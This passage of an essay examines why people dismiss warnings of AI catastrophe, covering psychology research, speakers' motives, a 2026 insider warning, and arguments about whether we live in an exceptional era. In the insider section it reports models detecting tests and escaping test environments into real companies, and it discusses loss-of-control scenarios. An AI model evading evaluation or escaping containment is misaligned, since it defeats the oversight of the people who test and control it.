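An AI catastrophe also feels remote to most people. According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, happen to strangers, or seem unlikely. A year before a friend's wedding, you might think about well-dressed guests and the value of love, but the day before, you wonder how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

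Robin Hanson, who proposed the leverage penalty, popularised the theory as "near" and "far" thinking. In Overcoming Bias' *Near-Far Summary*, he writes that thinking about one far aspect of a thing brings its other far aspects to mind. LessWrong's *near far thinking* lists unlikely global events, symbolic concerns and confident predictions among the far aspects. If Hanson is right, talk of AI catastrophe prompts people to declare their values when they should be estimating its probability. Believers would be as prone to this as scoffers, and Hanson thinks far minds are "more deluded and hypocritical" in general.

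The experiments behind the theory have not replicated well. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 11,775 people, mostly young adults, through 78 laboratories. Participants chose whether to describe everyday actions by their purpose ("securing the house") or by the physical step ("putting a key in the lock"). Distance in time shifted answers towards purposes by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original studies, and distance in space by 0.04, compared with 0.55. Unlikelihood, the kind of distance that matters most for a claim people find far-fetched, shifted answers by 0.03. A separate project, SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), repeated 20 randomly selected studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

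Defenders of the theory reply in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that the project by Calderon and colleagues had many inattentive participants and some poor translations. They found an effect of distance in time both when they reanalysed part of the project's data and when they ran a new study. There may therefore be some effect, but Hanson's larger account depends on a strong one.

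Experimenters can change how relevant a risk seems to a person's own life. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people use an AI system to write a story about their own lives after a policy failure. One experiment (1,007 people) was about a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding, and another (894 people) was about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with people who read an expert's story on the same topic, the writers felt the risk was closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Their support for related policies rose by 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding.

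Neither topic was AI catastrophe. But the stories were invented, so writing one gave people no evidence about how often satellites are attacked. Imagining an attack for a few minutes made the risk feel closer without making it more probable. Likewise, a risk can feel remote and still be quite likely.

### Embarrassment and science fiction

People who repeat a strange claim risk being laughed at. In 2023, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* listed signs of an "AI doomer", including having "watched/read too much sci-fi". It also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, comparing belief in AI doom to an apocalyptic religion. Someone who half agrees with the warnings can see from this that admitting it might invite ridicule.

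Some people who worry about AI catastrophe try to avoid being dismissed by asking for less. The Argument describes a split between Yudkowsky's camp, which wants a ban on superintelligence, and a more moderate camp, which thinks extreme-sounding views put people off. Yudkowsky complains that the moderates say AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. A listener could reasonably conclude from such a mild request that the speaker doesn't mean the warning.

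It is harder to show that embarrassment changes what people believe than that it changes what they will say. At a Harvard book talk in March 2026, social pressure may even have favoured the warning about AI. Soares, a co-author of the book and president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes, then joined a moderated conversation and answered questions. Kestin and Soares compared anonymous answers from 89 people before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

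The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, the speaker helped write up the results, and there was no comparison group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers, so their survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being at the talk.

Science fiction gives people another reason to dismiss claims of AI catastrophe. In Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the top misconception was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates about AI risk, records two speakers who argued that fiction and culture have conditioned the public to fear AI. Trippenbach and colleagues instead suspect that films help people imagine a loss of control but make it seem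 as unreal as a superhero villain.

Both effects are plausible, and neither has much to do with whether the danger is real. Novelists need villains and would write about murderous machines in either case, so the resemblance to fiction is almost no evidence for or against the danger.

People who warn of AI catastrophe can invite the comparison by telling stories of their own. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that releases a seemingly mild virus, which later causes hundreds of rare cancers that people need the AI to cure. They stress that this is only one possible route to disaster. A detailed story is always less likely than the general claim it illustrates, because every detail has to come true. A reader can therefore find the virus far-fetched and still have learned little about the general claim.

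### Fear of death

Another explanation comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death cling to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* triggers this defence and leads people to dismiss the message. They admit that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that it happens with AI warnings.

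Terror management theory holds that reminders of death bring death to mind, and that those thoughts make people defensive. The evidence for the first step is fairly good. *Registered Replication Report Study 3 From Trafimow and Hughes 2012* (2025), with 3,447 participants at 22 laboratories, found that reminders prompt thoughts of death. The evidence that these thoughts make people defensive is much weaker. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories tested 2,220 people and could not reproduce a classic result from 1994. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests that a recent review of more than 800 studies may be the end of the theory.

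Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence also counts against the fear-of-death explanation. They report that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low while searches about suicides linked to chatbots surged. People avoiding the thought of death would have avoided both. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with rousing the public, and attribute its success to living memories of bombed cities. That explanation depends on how easily people could picture the disaster and doesn't require fear of death.

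### Which warnings people respond to

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested warnings directly on 1,063 people in the United States, whom they recruited through online panels in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. The messages came from a set of 18, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Even 18–24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

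This method ranks messages, so a message can come last and still persuade people. It also measures what would move people to act, which may differ from what they believe. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Someone may well think extinction is possible and still sign the petition about jobs because it seems more likely to achieve something.

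With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message could lower the theme's average. This happened with mental health, where people disliked a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. The researchers also have an interest in the results. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want a public movement for regulation, so their poor result for extinction messages is unlikely to be wishful thinking, though it does suit their argument that campaigners should begin with everyday harms.

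### Unfamiliarity among experts

Experts might dismiss the danger because they haven't heard the arguments for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

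Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. This gap was wider than the previous one.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement, but worry could equally come first and lead people to read the literature. About ten respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their jobs and strongly rejected the statement that the risks are overstated. In a sample of this size, they alone could produce much of a weak correlation. Field recruited most of them through the fellowship that also funded the survey. With a 10% response rate, the other respondents may not be typical of their field either.

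Field also ran a randomised experiment, which is better evidence about causes. Each person read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people continued past the reading, but the result doesn't support the hope that explaining the argument to sceptics would change their minds.

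Many of these experts weren't dismissive anyway. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

### When ignoring a clever argument makes sense

Quick dismissal can also be a deliberate policy. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the essay about crackpot histories that Cegłowski cites, begins with a friend who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that anyone shown a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however inconvenient. Alexander defends the applicants. If you can't tell good arguments from bad ones in some field, and clever people can make a convincing case for almost anything, then failing to refute an argument tells you very little about whether it is true, and you may be right to ignore it.

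Being unable to refute a theory is little evidence that it is true if false theories would stump you as often as true ones. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Refusing to be persuaded by a theory just because you can't refute it also protects you from cults and fraudsters, who rely on victims who follow an argument wherever it leads.

But a policy can be right nearly every time and still be a bad one. Suppose a homeowner receives 100 letters, each warning of a dangerous gas pipe and offering to replace it for £5,000. Ninety-nine come from swindlers, but one is true, and ignoring it will lead to an explosion that costs £200,000. Throwing every letter away is the right response 99% of the time and costs £200,000 in total. Believing every letter costs £500,000. Paying an independent engineer £60 to check each time, and replacing the one faulty pipe, costs £11,000.

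Alexander's policy is therefore better than believing every clever argument, but it fails when missing one warning would do more harm than checking them all. It is especially risky if the mistake can't be undone, or if everyone else is also ignoring the warning because they assume somebody has looked into it. This doesn't mean giving in to Pascal's mugger, because the homeowner's estimate of one in a hundred comes from counting letters, and the warning is easy to check.

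If you ignore an argument, you keep your prior, which need not be close to zero. A person who can't judge the case for AI catastrophe might defer to AI researchers, whose median estimate of its probability is 5%, and would then have no grounds for calling the claim absurd.

### A check in dull words

You can test whether tone is affecting your own estimate. Write down a probability for the claim as you first heard it, then restate the claim as dully as you can and estimate again. A dull version might go like this:

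> Several companies are trying to make software that plans and does research better than any person. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such software does what its makers intend. If the companies succeed within ten years and the software does something else, people may be unable to stop it, and most of them could die.

When a claim is reworded, the event and the date have to stay the same. If "most of them could die" becomes "there could be adverse outcomes", you are estimating the chance of a different event.

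The Argument does something similar for one premise, that a superintelligence could defeat us. The reviewer compares our plans for containing one to a five-year-old's attempts to fool a parent. The child denies touching the superglue, not realising that the glue all over their hands shows they did. The comparison makes it easier to see why a much better planner would win, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such an AI or that it would want to harm us. The reviewer finished the book still unsure whether people can shape what an AI wants.

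If your estimate changes when the claim is restated in dull language, the original wording was probably influencing it, either lowering it by sounding strange or raising it by sounding dramatic. You can apply the same test to the reassuring view, which can sound just as odd. It holds that a company will create a mind cleverer than all of humanity and that this mind will carry out our tasks for ever.

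Your second answer may stay close to your first because you remember it. You can avoid this by giving the vivid version to some friends and the dull version to others, then comparing their numbers. A gap between the groups would show that the wording matters, but not which number is nearer the truth. For that, Alexander recommends recording your forecasts and checking how often they come true. If a third of the things you give a 1% chance happen, you are dismissing things as absurd too quickly.

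## Whether a speaker's motives are evidence about the claim

People also judge a warning by the speaker's motives. Motives affect how much we should trust the speaker, but a bad motive doesn't show that the danger isn't real. Listeners may still dismiss the danger for this reason if an AI company seems to warn of extinction to advertise its product, or if an employee seems to do so to feel important.

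### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a belief because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé claimed to have discovered the ring shape of the benzene molecule in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out that the dream was no evidence for or against the ring, and that chemists had to test the idea. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives an example closer to the comparison between AI risk and religion. Freud would have committed the fallacy if he had told a patient that her reasons for believing in God must be faulty because she needed a strong father figure.

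People can make the same mistake in a speaker's favour. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents wouldn't elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had instead cost her campaign donations, people might admire her courage, but her courage wouldn't make the position right.

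C. S. Lewis attacked a common form of the fallacy in a 1941 essay, naming it Bulverism after an imaginary man called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly.

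Lewis's remedy is to check the claim first. If a man thinks he has a large balance at the bank, we have to do the sum to find out whether he is right. We can't find out by studying his wishes, though if he got the sum wrong, they may help explain the error.

That is good advice when you can do the sum. But most readers can't inspect an AI company's unreleased models, so they have to take somebody's word for part of the case, and it matters how reliable that person is. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Genetic Fallacy*, using the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't evaluate all the positions it has searched, but we trust its move because we know how the program selects moves.

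An unreliable source is rarely evidence against a claim, even though a reliable source is good evidence for one. Klement's example is a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. It is right about half the time, so the fact that someone got a belief from it is not evidence for or against the belief. A belief's origin counts against it only if the source is what Klement calls "anti-reliable", meaning it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones.

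### How far a warning should move you

Suppose you give AI catastrophe a 5% chance before you hear from anyone who works at an AI company. You think there's a 50% chance that insiders will warn the public if the danger is real, and a 25% chance if it isn't. If they do warn, the likelihood ratio is 50% ÷ 25% = 2, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19 and the probability rises from 5% to about 9.5%.

Now suppose a critic convinces you that insiders profit from sounding alarmed and would have warned with probability 0.5 whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, and your estimate returns to 5%. The critic has given you a reason to disregard the testimony, but no reason to go below 5%. Dropping to zero because of the motive would be the genetic fallacy.

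To lower your estimate below 5%, the critic would have to show that insiders are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. This could be true, because a company with a dangerous product might hide the danger, while a company with a harmless one might boast about its power. If insiders warned with probability 0.25 when the danger was real and 0.5 when it wasn't, a warning would lower your estimate to about 2.6%. But silence would raise it to about 7.3%, so the critic would have to accept insiders' silence as evidence of danger.

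All these probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The answer depends heavily on the probability that insiders would warn without good reason. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the same warning would raise your estimate from 5% to about 34%.

People can give a false warning because they are lying or because they are honestly mistaken. Suppose the 0.25 is made up of 0.10 for lies and 0.15 for honest mistakes. Proof that the speakers are sincere is useful, but it removes only the 0.10, because sincere people can still be wrong. The ratio then rises from 2 to 3.3, and your estimate rises from 9.5% to about 15%.

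### The September 2026 warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years of AI research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Gambling with our lives*). According to VandeHei and Allen, he also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade is out, that senior staff soften their language in the press, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Two days later the post had passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

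Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. In the same reply, he gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. NDTV reports that he also called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about a superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks was posting in a personal capacity. Newport writes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that these replies were more shocking than the resignation itself.

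Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) also quotes him saying "most people could die". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, attributed the Anthropic researcher's warning to "fear of data centers, fear of change" and other fears, according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

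Coxon's post was partly a claim about what insiders believe. The replies from Hubinger and Marks are strong evidence for that claim, since they described their own views and those of their colleagues. It is harder to say how much these beliefs should affect anyone else's estimate of the danger.

### Reasons to give the warning more weight

Speaking out cost Coxon money. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months, that employees' shares vest after six, and that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This makes it hard to argue that he was advertising Anthropic for money. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, and attention can be a reward too. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and disagrees with Coxon about extinction, thinks he acted in good faith. Lambert says Coxon arranged an exclusive story with *The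 Wall Street Journal* before posting, but that nobody expected the post to spread so far.

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they didn't make the same sacrifice. But Hubinger said publicly that his employer has no plan for controlling the technology it is racing to build, a few months after the company had filed to sell shares to the public. A wish to advertise would explain why employees call AI powerful better than it would explain why they say the company can't yet make it safe. VandeHei and Allen report that some critics think the companies want regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. That motive might explain a request for expensive safety rules, but it is a poor explanation for warnings that could lead to a ban. Huamani reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

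Christiano also criticised an organisation he was joining. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, had just appointed him to its board when he said that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on a path to an acceptable level of risk, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. This could be self-serving in another way, because greater danger makes his new job more important.

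His change of view is better evidence than his willingness to criticise OpenAI. He had worried about AI throughout his career, but Semafor describes him as having long believed that it would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Constantin reports that recent progress led him to see a meaningful risk. Alarm from someone who used to be calmer is more likely to reflect a change in the world. You learn very little when someone who has always been alarmed repeats the warning, because you would have expected it anyway.

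Insiders also know things that outsiders don't, but that knowledge supports some of their statements more than others. The head of alignment science at Anthropic should know whether the company has a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon can say from experience that models often recognise when someone is testing them. Marks pointed to models that had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already admitted. These observations deserve a lot of weight. Hubinger's 10% is a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet, so his access to today's models helps him less.

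Coxon's inside knowledge added less to his warning than the size of his audience suggests. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and that he feared competition would push it to do so later. Admitting this makes him more believable, but it also means he was not revealing hidden wrongdoing. A reporter at Fortune (2026) thought the warning deserved attention but still asked for more information and "receipts".

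### Reasons to give it less weight

People who already feared AI had a good reason to work at Anthropic, which, as Huamani notes, has long marketed itself as the more safety-minded company. Its staff are therefore not a random sample of AI researchers. Suppose a town sets up a flood committee, and most of the residents who join already think the river will burst its banks. If the committee voted unanimously that a flood was coming, the vote would be better evidence of who joined than of a coming flood. The vote of a member who joined expecting no flood, then changed their mind after measuring the water, would be stronger evidence.

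Self-selection also makes Marks's remark about senior staff hard to interpret. Senior people may be more worried because they have seen more, or because they joined earlier, when few people without strong views about AI would have considered working at such a company.

Colleagues influence one another, too. Lambert writes that people at the leading AI companies, and Anthropic in particular, "operate with a religious energy", and that anyone who lives in that environment will end up with a distorted view of technical progress. He bases this on his own encounters and on what his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic say, so his sample isn't random either. He also admits that many insiders bet on AI early and forecast its abilities better than he could have. He thinks they now expect too much from self-improving AI, because people and organisations will still slow the work down and models remain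 weak at some kinds of reasoning.

If the insiders formed their views together, counting each warning separately overstates the evidence. Three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 8 and raise a 5% prior to about 30%. If all three people had simply absorbed the same office opinion, the combined ratio would still be 2, which would raise the prior only to 9.5%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". His view may not be fully independent either, since Hubinger had already given a similar figure, but Hinton doesn't work at Anthropic and has his own reasons for worrying.

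You may also have counted some of this evidence already. Nolan points out that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a typical estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it. If your 5% prior came from a survey like that, it already includes many researchers' opinions, so it shouldn't rise much when you learn that one of them says 10%.

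Anyone who holds shares in Anthropic or OpenAI has a financial interest in what the public believes about AI, and that is a fair reason to give their word less weight. Nolan reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June to sell shares, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own sale. According to Huamani, some sceptics see talk of danger as a way to make the products seem all-powerful.

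It is less clear whether a financial interest encourages warnings or reassurance. Executives at both companies have also argued that more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time, which investors might like to hear too. If a wish to sell shares can explain both the warnings and the reassurance, it doesn't explain why a particular employee chose to warn rather than reassure.

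Together, these points support a modest likelihood ratio for the insiders' forecasts, perhaps between 1 and 3, which would move a 5% prior to between 5% and 14%. This range is a judgement, and a reader who thinks the insiders reached their views independently could defend a higher one.

### The critics' motives

Emil Michael had reasons of his own to dismiss a warning from an Anthropic researcher. The Next Web describes a long dispute between them over military use of AI. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, while Michael wanted software for "all lawful purposes". In August a judge struck down a supply-chain designation against Anthropic as retaliation, and an appeal was pending when Michael spoke. *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that months earlier he had accused Anthropic's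 chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a "God complex".

Michael would probably have rejected Coxon's warning whether or not it was sound, so his rejection has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change your estimate. His motives are not evidence that Coxon is right, either. His remark about fear is a clear case of Bulverism, because he explains why people believe the warning without saying which part of it is false. He did suggest that the free market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms. People can at least argue about that claim, but it gives no reason to think a market could correct a loss of control after it happened.

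Lambert also has a stake, which he discloses. He supports open models, which anyone can download and run, and he worries that a serious attack using one would lead governments to restrict them. He thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. His interest in open models is a reason to discount that opinion somewhat, but not his argument that human bottlenecks will slow AI's self-improvement, because readers can check that argument themselves.

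Professional pride can affect critics in less obvious ways. Someone who has spent twenty years mastering a skill may not want to believe that a machine will soon surpass them at it. A researcher who has said for years that AI can't do something has a reputation to protect, as does one who has predicted disaster. People who warn about AI can also gain by criticising others who do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains that some of the "least sensible voices" on AI risk used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. He may well be right, but his company benefits if the public sees him as more sober than they are.

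Almost everyone has some interest in believing that life will go on as normal. If the warnings are wrong, nobody has to change career, support unpopular laws or worry about whether their children will grow up. This motive is harder to spot than a shareholding because so many people have it, including people who work at AI companies. Broad public calm is therefore weak evidence of safety, since many people would stay calm even if the danger were real. People can usually dismiss a warning without giving anything up, so a casual dismissal is weaker evidence of what someone believes than Coxon's resignation was.

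### Whether a wish to matter leads to alarm

The grandiosity charge is about one motive, the wish to matter. Critics usually connect this wish with alarm about AI, but people can satisfy it as well by building a machine that cures every disease as by saving humanity from one that kills everybody. Most of the people Becker criticises hope for the first kind of machine, and Rao's diagnosis covers hope as well as fear.

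The same people can hold both views. In Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think no rival will act as responsibly. Nolan reports that Marks also named fear of "less responsible" competitors as a reason companies keep building. If this belief comes from self-importance, it has made people both more afraid of AI and more willing to build it. The belief could equally be an accurate judgement of the competitors.

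Sceptics can also satisfy a wish to matter, by being the only person who sees through a panic. So the wish may make people more willing to take any bold position. If so, readers should discount the most dramatic claims on both sides, and they can't use the motive to choose between predictions of doom and utopia.

This argument rests on what seems plausible, because Cegłowski and Rao offer impressions and no measurements. A proper study would take people who have not yet formed a view about AI, measure how much they want to matter, and later record which view they adopt. It would need to include people who become enthusiasts and people who come to think AI is ordinary technology, since a strong wish to matter among the worried would mean little if everyone else who argues about AI in public shared it.

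## Estimating the chance of living in an exceptional era

Whatever the speaker's motives, some critics assign a low prior probability to the claim that AI will soon transform or destroy civilisation, without studying the technology. They reason that anyone who believes the claim also expects to live through one of the most important moments in history, which most people who ever lived did not.

### DeBoer's principle

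The essayist Freddie deBoer put a number on this thought in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* in 2024. He was answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to bring an enormous revolution soon. DeBoer assumes that modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years and will last another 50,000, and that Harari will live for 100 years. He then asks how likely Harari's life is to overlap with the most important period in human history. His answer is 0.33%, but he misplaced the decimal point. As Alexander points out in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, 100 years is 0.033% of 300,000, or one part in 3,000.

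The correction strengthens deBoer's argument by making his figure ten times smaller. But the corrected figure is too low for the question he asks, because it doesn't account for the length of the period. A 100-year life overlaps a 100-year period if it starts at any point in a window of about 200 years, which doubles the chance to 0.067%.

DeBoer takes the name from cosmology, where the Copernican principle holds that humans don't observe the universe from a privileged place. He wants people who write about AI to assume that they don't live at a privileged time either. He allows for exceptions but asks for extraordinary evidence, partly because people naturally overrate the importance of their own era.

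His arithmetic works only if every century is equally likely to be the important one. In a follow-up, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer says we are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than extraordinary ones. But even if most centuries are ordinary, most people could live in extraordinary ones if those centuries have more people in them, just as most trains on a line can run half empty while most passengers ride in crowded ones.

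### Years, people or change

Alexander first checks the principle against history. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that an alarm reporting American missiles was false, and Alexander thinks humanity has probably never come closer to destroying itself. By deBoer's reasoning, the chance of this happening in deBoer's lifetime was tiny. It happened then because nuclear weapons are a recent invention. Alexander's other check is weaker. He says the biggest climate shock in 300,000 years also falls within deBoer's lifetime, but concedes in a footnote that a change about 130,000 years ago was larger, though more gradual.

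He then adapts an argument from the philosopher Toby Ord. To estimate the chance that an event falls in your lifetime, you ask what causes such events and how much of that cause falls within your lifetime.

Asteroid strikes don't depend on what people do, so calendar time is the right thing to count. The chance that the largest asteroid strike in human history comes during a given 100-year life is about 0.03%, and here Alexander agrees with deBoer. For the greatest playwright in history, the right thing to count is people, because each person born could be that playwright. About 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now, a figure deBoer also gives, so there is about a 7% chance that the greatest playwright is among them. For nuclear weapons, global warming or a technological revolution, Alexander counts technical and economic change, and far more of that happens in a lifetime today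 than in the Stone Age.

Change is harder to measure than years or people. World output was about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now, so two-thirds of the whole increase came in his lifetime. Alexander thinks this exaggerates recent progress. A farmer whose harvest grows from 10 bushels to 100 has made a bigger advance than one whose harvest grows from 10,000 to 10,100, though both gain about the same amount of corn. He therefore uses logarithms, which give every tenfold increase the same weight:

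share of change in a lifetime = log(output now ÷ output at birth) ÷ log(output now ÷ output at the start)

This gives him about 20%. He gets about 15% from total factor productivity, which measures how much people produce from a given amount of labour and capital, and he settles on 15%.

Both numbers are rough. Alexander estimated the 15% by eye from a paper, and the 20% depends on where history starts. deBoer's lifetime contains 20% of the change if the count begins when world output was $500 billion a year, but 9% if it begins with a million people living on $1,000 a year each. Even half of Alexander's 15% is more than 200 times deBoer's corrected figure, though, so Alexander's main objection still holds.

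### Testing the 30% and the 7%

To apply this reasoning about past inventions to a future one, Alexander uses Robin Hanson's definition of a "singularity" as an economic change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Two such changes have happened. If each had a 15% chance of falling within a modern lifetime's worth of change, Alexander doubles that to estimate a 30% chance of a third in our lifetimes.

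Doubling actually gives the expected number of revolutions, meaning the average you would count over many such lifetimes. An expected number can exceed one, and a probability can't. If history had contained ten revolutions, the same step would have produced a "chance" of 150%. To find the chance of at least one, you work out the chance that both miss the lifetime and subtract it from 1:

1 − (1 − 0.15)² ≈ 28%

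If revolutions instead arrive at random, at an average of 0.3 per lifetime, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. So Alexander does confuse the two quantities, but the mistake adds only two to four percentage points.

A bigger problem is that Alexander infers a rate from only two events. At the usual 95% confidence level, a history with two revolutions is compatible with an underlying average of about 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the chance for a modern lifetime between 4% and 66%. He also has to assume that the coming decades will bring as much change as the last four decades, which contained no third revolution. And his 30% is the chance of a transformation, not of an AI catastrophe, since farming and industry changed how nearly everyone lived without killing most of them.

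Alexander also uses the 7% figure to answer the objection that it would be an absurd coincidence for people who expect the end of the world to be the ones who live through it. He argues that if the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all the humans who ever lived would be alive to see it, so being among them would be about as surprising as being born in North America.

That is the chance of finding yourself in the last generation if this generation turns out to be the last. As Alexander says, it isn't the chance that this generation is the last. Suppose a school closes today, and a tenth of all the pupils it ever had are in the building. The fraction would be the same whether everyone expected the closure or a freak flood caused it, so you can't use it to work out how likely the closure was.

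Alexander nevertheless ends by suggesting "maybe 7%" for an apocalypse in your lifetime, with a footnote about his doubts. He mentions the doomsday argument as a possible way to calculate it. In one version, you treat yourself as equally likely to hold any place in the queue of all humans who will ever be born. If n people have been born so far, the chance that no more than x will follow is

x ÷ (n + x)

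With about 115 billion people born already, and perhaps 10 billion more over the next 80 years, this comes to 8%. The calculation uses no information about weapons, diseases or AI, and philosophers dispute the assumption about the queue. The agreement between 7% and 8% doesn't confirm either figure.

### Whether slowing growth helps deBoer

DeBoer answers Alexander with the economist Robert Gordon's argument that American progress slowed after about 1970. An American who jumped from 1910 to 1960 would find ordinary homes with plumbing, electric light, refrigerators and cars, while one who jumped from 1960 to 2010 would mostly find better versions of familiar things. By deBoer's figures, infant mortality fell from about 15% in the 1910s to 2.6% in 1960 and 0.6% in 2010.

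This is a good argument against assuming that progress follows a smooth exponential curve. It also weakens Alexander's estimate. If the next few decades bring half as much change as he assumes, the expected number of revolutions falls to 0.15 and the chance of at least one to about 14%.

The size of the slowdown depends on the measure, though. Infant mortality fell by about 12 percentage points in the earlier half-century and by 2 in the later one, but the proportional declines were closer, at factors of 5.8 and 4.3. Growth can also be slower than in 1950 and still much faster than in nearly every earlier century. And the danger from a particular technology doesn't depend on the average pace of progress. For example, Petrov's alarm went off in 1983, more than a decade into the slowdown.

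DeBoer's account of history also counts against his principle. If, as he says, life changed more between 1870 and 1970 than at any other time, then people born in 1870 lived in an exceptional era, yet anyone applying his principle then would have thought this very unlikely. He objects that, on Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason as we do to think their times extraordinary. That is true, but by deBoer's own account many of them were right.

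### MacAskill's much smaller prior

DeBoer assumed humanity would last another 50,000 years. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, considers a future in which people settle other stars, and gets a far smaller prior. He tests the claim that "we are among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He counts people as influential if they can do a great deal of expected good by spending a given amount of resources now rather than investing them for later.

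He starts from the self-sampling assumption, which tells you to treat yourself, before looking at any evidence, as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If m people out of n have some property, then

prior probability that you have it = m ÷ n

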